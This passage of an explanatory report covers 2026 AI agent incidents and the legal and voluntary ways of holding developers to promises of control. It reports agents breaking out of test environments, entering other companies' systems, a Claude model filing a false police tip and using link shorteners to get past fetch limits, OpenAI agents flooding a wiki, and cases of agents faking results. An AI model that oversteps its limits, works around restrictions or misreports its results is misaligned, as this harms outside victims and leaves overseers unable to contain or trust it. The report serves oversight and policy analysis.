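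The incidents changed how Anthropic runs its tests. It had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of defence, and had generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since added a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside partners that test unreleased models with weakened safeguards to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, to state which targets are allowed, and to monitor the runs live.

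The UK's AISI reported its own incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August, after the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it routinely did in such tests at the time. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer does this. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

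### Do failures in tests count against the product?

OpenAI and Anthropic point out that the models in these hacking tests ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. When OpenAI reran part of its test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, it found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a safeguard in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

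This is a good reply to the claim that the incidents prove the products on sale are out of control. But a 100-fold drop can leave a substantial risk if the starting rate was high. A model that compromised something in half its runs would still do so in one run in 200 after the drop. The reply also doesn't support the companies' separate promise that they can control the models they use themselves. Developers often run their strongest models with the fewest restrictions, and these incidents are direct evidence of how well they contain those models.

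The defence works less well for Anthropic's next disclosure, which included an ordinary released model that nobody had asked to hack anything.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model filled it in as a witness who might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, so they lacked the limit that should have stopped the model.

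The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this case and others. Claude had also used a flaw to run commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

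Anthropic found most of these cases by widening the review it had begun in July. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training, because most of the behaviour involved Claude looking for a way around an obstacle instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given.

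Anthropic called the effects minimal, and that seems right for the police tip, partly because of a spam filter. Readers can do little to check the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic also didn't name most of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows that one of them was the Philadelphia police because the police announced it. Similarly, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

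Where reports do give the same kind of figures, the rates may not be comparable. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's nine of 43 is about one in five, almost 5,000 times as high. Anthropic counted every run in which several models might have reached the internet, while AISI counted runs in which one particularly reckless model had a connection and a hard hacking task, so the gap doesn't show that Claude behaved 5,000 times worse for AISI. A useful rate would count only runs in which the failure had a real chance to occur.

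### The wiki that OpenAI didn't mention

OpenAI's other embarrassment that summer was a failure of disclosure, whereas the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases mainly exposed failures of detection. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

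OpenAI admitted the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as another example of misalignment, similar to ones it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face incident was a security breach with a victim.

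That distinction is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond. It is a less convincing reason to stay silent, because agents that write to an outside website without permission have escaped a limit whether or not anyone gets hurt. A customer who wants to know how well OpenAI contains its agents would learn something from harmful and harmless incidents alike.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. It also released six reports on cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety problems. The process should increase both the share of incidents detected and the share disclosed. If it works, OpenAI's count of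 incidents will go up, which would not by itself show that its models are getting worse.

### What companies have to report

Some incident reports are compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act already include reporting rules for the most capable models, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU law sets a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

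| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
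| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the act; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in a 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
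| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | Annual reports from the new office | Nothing automatically |

These rules would have covered few of the 2026 incidents. The false police tip injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. The wiki, as The Next Web observes, fits none of the European categories cleanly. The Hugging Face break-in fits the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly well. In California, coverage of the break-in would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute at length.

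The deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a firm with poor monitoring can comply while reporting very little. Anthropic took six days to publish the three incidents it found in July, but the oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that. Early warnings don't start the deadlines either. The observation in late May could have prevented the break-in, but it would probably not have triggered a report because OpenAI's agents had not yet harmed any outside company.

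The Trump administration asked for much more in October, after the visa applications came to light. Its new Super Intelligence Task Force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility.

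"Rogue behaviour" would cover the wiki and the police tip as well as Hugging Face. But a task force can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. That takes a statute or an agency rule made under one, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Vice chair Emil Michael still had to build the system through which companies would report. Trump called the related accord that company leaders signed in September "morally binding". For now, the directive is best understood as a strong demand, though AI companies have good reasons to avoid antagonizing the government. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, and may still turn the demand into a rule.

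### How aviation learns from failures

The US collects reports of small aviation failures separately from its investigations of large ones. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, which gives pilots an incentive to report their own mistakes. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

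The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May would have been an ideal source for a system like this. It had noticed something odd that had not yet caused an accident, and the people who most needed the information did not have it. An AI version of the system could let such a team send a short account to a neutral body, which would remove the company's name and warn other developers. Anthropic might then have checked its own test environments in June. Existing legal protections for employees of AI companies mostly cover reports of serious danger or lawbreaking, so they do little for someone who wants to report a puzzling observation.

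The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the airlines and the FAA, investigates accidents. Operators must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage. Its investigators can enter the site, examine the aircraft and its records, and subpoena documents. The manufacturer and the airline supply expertise, but the board alone decides the probable cause. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month that gives the facts without a cause. Under that practice, Anthropic would not have needed to offer an explanation in July. The NTSB can't order changes, and courts can't use its finding of cause in a lawsuit for damages. Both limits help it focus on what went wrong rather than on who should pay.

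No AI investigator has comparable rights. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on terms that OpenAI agreed to. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the hacking incidents is more generous. It lasts an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information, but Anthropic also entered it voluntarily. State attorneys general can compel evidence, and California's is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in, after 15 states demanded that evidence be kept. But they investigate whether somebody broke the law, and a company that fears a lawsuit may become less willing to speculate in public about its mistakes.

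METR has called for companies to track incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further, proposing that the law force companies to accept "NTSB-level access" once an incident passes a set severity. That seems right for a case like Hugging Face, but it would be excessive for every false form submission, which a confidential reporting system could handle with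 fewer resources.

An AI agent can leave a far more detailed record than a plane, which matters because a victim may never notice an agent's intrusion, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide. Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts. A rule that developers must keep such records for a fixed period, and give them to an investigator after a serious incident, would require storage and some privacy safeguards. Without this rule, a company could routinely delete the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

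Airlines also report their flights and hours, so the NTSB can publish accidents per 100,000 flight hours. AI companies publish almost no comparable usage data for their agents. Weekly user numbers don't help much, because one user may ask for a recipe and another may leave 50 agents running overnight.

For the coding agent, the company could publish the number of tasks, the number of times customers pressed stop, and the number of stops that took longer than 30 seconds. Suppose customers pressed stop 40,000 times in a month and six stops were too slow. At exactly the promised rate of one failure in 10,000, there would be four slow stops a month on average, and six or more about one month in five. Twelve slow stops would be much stronger evidence that the true rate was higher than promised, since at the promised rate there would be that many only about one month in 1,000.

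## Can a company be held to the promise in law?

Suppose the coding agent's customers count twelve slow stops in a month. They would have good evidence that the company overstated how reliably its agent stops, but whether they could win a lawsuit depends largely on how the company worded the promise. Under American law, a company can be held liable for false statements of fact about a product, but mostly not for boasts too vague to be false, which lawyers call puffery.

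Advergize's *What Is Advertising Substantiation?* gives "the best pizza in town" as an example of puffery, because nobody can verify it. According to the law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025), an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for any claim that can be measured or otherwise proved true or false. Whether a statement is puffery can depend on context. "Our agent is safe" is probably puffery on a billboard, but it is much closer to a statement of fact when a salesman says it to a hospital that has just asked whether staff can interrupt the agent.

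### Three ways to word the promise

Microsoft's phrase "designed to remain controllable" is close to puffery. To prove it false, a plaintiff would need internal records showing that nobody designed for control, or that Microsoft knew the design couldn't work. No customer could have bought such a system because of the phrase, since none existed yet. The same words on the sales page of a working agent would be riskier, because a buyer could reasonably take them to mean that the controls work.

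"Administrators can stop any agent at once" is a factual claim. A customer can test it with a stopwatch, and the words "any" and "at once" make it easy to refute. If one agent keeps working on a build server for ten minutes after the administrator presses stop, the claim is false. The company might reply that nobody takes "at once" literally, which would probably excuse a delay of a few seconds but not ten minutes.

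"We will not release a system we cannot control" is a promise about future conduct. Breaking such a promise doesn't make it a false statement of fact. The promise is fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it, but that is hard to prove without internal messages. The promise also implies that the company already has some way to tell whether it can control a system. If it has no test and nobody in charge of deciding, a plaintiff could argue that the statement was misleading when the company made it.

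### Who can bring a case

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they can win | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order to stop or correct the claim; sometimes refunds; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order | Customers can't sue under it themselves |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general; in many states, customers too | Injunctions and refunds; penalties in cases that states bring | A customer usually has to show a loss |
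| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors, investors | Penalties, damages, prison for criminal fraud | Vague or forward-looking statements; proof of intent in most cases |
| Contract | The business customer | Damages, cancellation | Disclaimers and caps on damages |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Covers only catastrophic risk; good-faith exception |
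| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale | Research exemption |

### Advertising without evidence

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to prove that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that it is material, meaning it would matter to their choice. A federal appeals court set out this test in *FTC v. Pantron* (1994). The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

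The FTC's policy on advertising substantiation also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. If the company advertises that administrators can stop any agent immediately and runs its first tests a month later, it has broken this rule even if every test goes well. The FTC can therefore win by proving that the company lacked a reasonable basis for its claim, without proving that an agent is uncontrollable.

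How much evidence a company needs depends partly on what its advertisement says. If it uses words such as "tests prove", the FTC expects the company to have at least the level of evidence it advertised. A company that claimed "tests prove our stop fails less than once in 10,000 attempts" after 1,000 clean trials would fall short, since by the rule of three those trials support a bound of only about one in 330. If the advertisement doesn't claim a level of evidence, the agency weighs, among other things, how much harm a false claim could do, what the evidence would cost and what experts in the field would expect. Timing a stop button costs little compared with training a frontier model, so a company would struggle to justify weak evidence on grounds of cost.

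The legal duty is stronger than the remedies for breaching it. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting money for consumers directly from a court. A first offence usually ends in an order, and breaking that order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC and SEC have brought a number of cases over exaggerated claims about AI:

| Company | What it claimed | What the agency alleged | Result |
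|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | It used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments | It had not built this | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons, including a knife that a student took into a school | No fine; some schools could cancel their contracts |
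| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its voice system removed the need for people to take restaurant orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2025) | It sold the world's first "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 and notices to customers |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | No fine; notices to customers |

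These were settlements, so no judge had to decide which claims were puffery. Both the companies and the penalties were small by the standards of frontier AI. Evolv's case is the most relevant to controllability because the company sold safety equipment, and a customer could discover a failure only when it was too late. The Workado case is a good model for one about a stop function, since the FTC only had to compare an advertised rate with a measured one. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

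Frontier developers may be next. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an anonymous source's account that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and that the FTC plans to compel executives to testify. If that is right, the agency will be able to compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers knew at the time, which outsiders have never been able to do. The FTC may still conclude that the marketing was too vague to be deceptive.

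### State consumer law

States have their own bans on deceptive practices, and many let customers sue. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can win refunds and an injunction. A state appeals court held in 2003 that private plaintiffs must prove an advertisement false, whereas public prosecutors may demand the evidence behind it. The coding agent's customer would therefore need its own logs of slow stops. It couldn't win just by showing that the company ran too few trials.

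Attorneys general don't have these problems, and some have started to sue. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, accusing it of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa's attorney general said that OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe even though the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt others. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the approach with consumer protection litigation that won $942 million from Meta, so these cases could cost OpenAI far more than any of the FTC and SEC settlements above.

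The states' main complaint is about what a chatbot says to its users, and a judge could decide it without considering whether anyone can stop the system. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, went further in September by asking the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that this motion was still pending in November, and that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. This doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the pause, because OpenAI was already holding back its largest planned training run in August.

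The closest precedent for a claim of control comes from cars. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since drivers still had to pay attention and be ready to take over. It gave Tesla time to change its marketing before it would suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. Even a product name can therefore amount to a factual claim about who is in control, so an AI company that sells a "control plane" should probably make sure that the product controls the agents.

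### Statements to investors

An investor who sues for securities fraud must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that the investor relied on it in buying or selling shares and lost money as a result. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. "Designed to remain controllable" would be a poor basis for either kind of case, because courts often treat such language as too vague for an investor to rely on. Federal law also protects many predictions if the company attaches meaningful warnings.

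That protection doesn't cover an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Buyers can also sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration statement without having to prove intent. This matters to Anthropic, which filed an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026. In it, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry may be able to underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

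Such a warning gives a company some protection if a disaster follows, but it has to be honest. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors continue a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent, because it had described a security risk as hypothetical when it allegedly knew of an actual problem. By the same logic, a company that knows its stop signal doesn't reach build servers could mislead investors by writing that its controls "may" fail.

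### What the customer's contract can do

A business customer can often avoid arguing about puffery by writing the promise into the contract. It could copy in the full claim about the coding agent, including the version number, the 30 seconds and the one failure in 10,000, and add a right to cancel and recover its losses if the agent misses the target. The customer would then have to prove only that the company made the promise and broke it, and that the breach caused a loss, even if the company had good intentions.

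The difficulty is getting the company to sign. Software suppliers' standard terms often disclaim any promise they don't list, exclude earlier sales claims, and cap damages at the previous year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses a $3 million database to the agent would recover at most $100,000, even if it won its claim. A large bank may be able to negotiate a better cap, but a small shop usually can't. A supplier's refusal to accept liability for its own stop function is some evidence that it doubts the function works, although it may only reflect an ordinary dislike of open-ended liability.

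### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), which also sets the 15-day deadline for incident reports, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These rules apply even if nobody has bought anything, and they cover statements to a newspaper or a legislature as well as advertisements.

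The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain conduct by the model. That conduct includes "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The ban would therefore cover a false claim that a company could contain a model able to cause such a disaster, but not a false claim about the coding agent's 30-second stop if the worst the agent could do was delete a customer's database.

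There is an exception for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If executives honestly believed that a monitor worked but nobody had tested it, the attorney general could argue that their belief was unreasonable. That reading would bring the law close to the FTC's requirement of a reasonable basis.

A harder case would be one like Anthropic's risk report, whose public version left out examples that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. A claim that this broke the law would probably fail, because SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as they explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic had also shown METR the fuller version, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do.

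Legislators softened the bill before passing it. They added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act sets fines only for large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

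A different clause of the act may be the most useful for enforcing a pledge such as "we will not release a system we cannot control". A large developer has to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. If the company puts the pledge in its framework, the state only has to prove that the company released a system it couldn't control, not that it lied. The company can still rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

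The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this clause in February 2026. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over this or anything else under the act. The first dispute about a framework thus became a dispute about how to read it, and a pledge that depends on the words "cannot control" would be even more open to interpretation.

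Federal law could also displace SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Congress had still not regulated AI.

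### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to take measures against several risks, including loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duty applies whether or not a company has promised anything about control, so European regulators don't have to find that a promise was false.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Members of the public can file complaints, and people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations confidentially. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million.

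A company's statements still matter when they answer a question from the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 101* provides for fines if a company intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A developer takes little risk in telling a conference that its models "will remain under human control". If the AI Office then asks how often the controls fail, a vague answer may count as incomplete.

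*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into outside organisations, because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

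The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had doubted in October that the act covers such failures. The exemption for testing applies before a model goes on the market, so it should be harder to invoke for a model that the company was already selling. Enforcement is also limited by staffing, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

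### The suit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They allege that the companies know of no reliable method to control their systems. They also quote executives' warnings at length and add that the companies "are not wrong". The complaint is almost the reverse of a case about a broken promise, because it doesn't accuse the companies of exaggerating how well they control their models.

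The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- developing AI that improves itself
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

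They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. According to Swenson, they want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

By 13 November no defendant had filed a response, but several defences are fairly predictable. The companies will probably argue that the nonprofits have not lost money or property. The nonprofits can reply that, under a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling, an advocacy group can qualify if it had to spend its own resources responding to the practice, beyond preparing a lawsuit. The companies can also argue that a practice is "unlawful" only if it breaks some other law. That argument is strong on AGI, because no general law forbids building it, but weaker on hacking, which is already a crime, although prosecutors normally have to prove intent. Finally, the companies can argue that legislators should decide whether to halt an entire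 technology. Even a judge who agreed with the plaintiffs about everything else might hesitate to write an order defining which models are too advanced.

If the case survives, the companies may have to be more specific about control than any customer has required. To rebut the allegation that no reliable method exists, they would have to present their methods as evidence, which the plaintiffs' experts could examine. No court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on whether a frontier developer's claim of controllability was true. The existing cases concern what AI products could do, how chatbots treat their users, or whether companies may build the technology.

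Promises of restraint have also brought legal trouble. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. A company is therefore legally safer pledging on its own not to release a system it can't control than agreeing on that pledge with its competitors.

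### Does liability teach companies to say less?

The November complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as evidence against his company. That would make any company lawyer nervous about candour, since an executive who had kept quiet would have given the plaintiffs less to quote.

The same worry applies to promises. Suppose that advertising "our stop fails at most once in 10,000 attempts" would earn the coding agent's company an extra $2 million, and advertising "you stay in control" would earn it $1.5 million. If the precise claim has a 10% chance of costing $10 million in court, its expected value falls to $1 million, and the company will choose the slogan. Customers then learn less, even though the law is meant to protect them. Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* makes a similar argument about breakfast cereal,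 where health claims in advertisements led rival companies to compete on health and gave the public useful information. It recommends weighing the harm from a false claim against the benefit of a true one. A false claim about a stop button can do much more harm than one about cereal, so a strict standard is easier to justify for stop buttons.

The usual reply is that the law can also require companies to speak. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that penalties for false statements made in bad faith do more good than harm if developers must also disclose enough detail about catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators, so they can't avoid liability by publishing nothing.

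This only partly answers the objection for catastrophic risk, because a developer can meet a duty to summarise with a very general summary. The act also has developers send summaries of risks from internal use to a state office in confidence, so the public won't see them, even though some of the worst known failures of control have happened inside the companies. It doesn't help the coding agent's customers either. If the law required every seller of agents to publish its rate of late stops, customers could compare the promise "you stay in control" with that rate.

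## Have AI companies kept their earlier safety pledges?

Courts have hardly tested AI companies' claims about control, so a customer deciding whether to trust a new promise has to look at how the companies treated their earlier ones. AI companies have been making safety pledges to governments and the public since 2023. They have kept some and rewritten others, and many are worded so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether they were kept.

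### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect the weights of unreleased models, share information about risks, and report publicly what their models can and can't do.

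In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately. They disagreed in about a quarter of cases, which the whole team then settled.

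The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. OpenAI met 25 items and Anthropic met 24, but the scorers disagreed so often at first that this difference doesn't mean much.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) This matters for control because a developer can't shut down a stolen copy. Companies scored next lowest, at 34%, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

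Some high scores mean less than they seem to. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they met those items automatically. All 16 reported what their models can do, which any company selling a product would do anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that the public record doesn't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

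Their scores also measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company with excellent security for its weights could score zero on that item because it kept the details from thieves, while another could earn a point by describing a practice that its staff often skip. The 53% is therefore the share of items for which companies had published adequate evidence, and the share they had carried out could be higher or lower.

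None of the 30 items covers whether anyone can stop or correct a model, so a company could have scored 100% without ever testing whether it could stop one.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies came much closer to a promise about control at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The number of signatories later rose to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

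Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. The other eight, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not. The 12 that published kept this pledge, most of them before any law required a framework. Keeping it was also worthwhile because California can now penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework.

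The promise not to develop a dangerous system is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for a young industry, but a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

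The low scores on two points matter more for control than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" with no way to measure them. OpenAI scored highest on safeguards against losing control of a model, at 30%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. A company with such a framework could build a system it can't control and still claim it had never crossed its threshold.

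xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how a measurable threshold can disappear. Its draft framework contained specific limits on capability. In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests. The final framework came out the following month without those limits. Since they had appeared only in a draft, xAI broke no rule that it had formally adopted. It did release Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. It published a card some weeks later.

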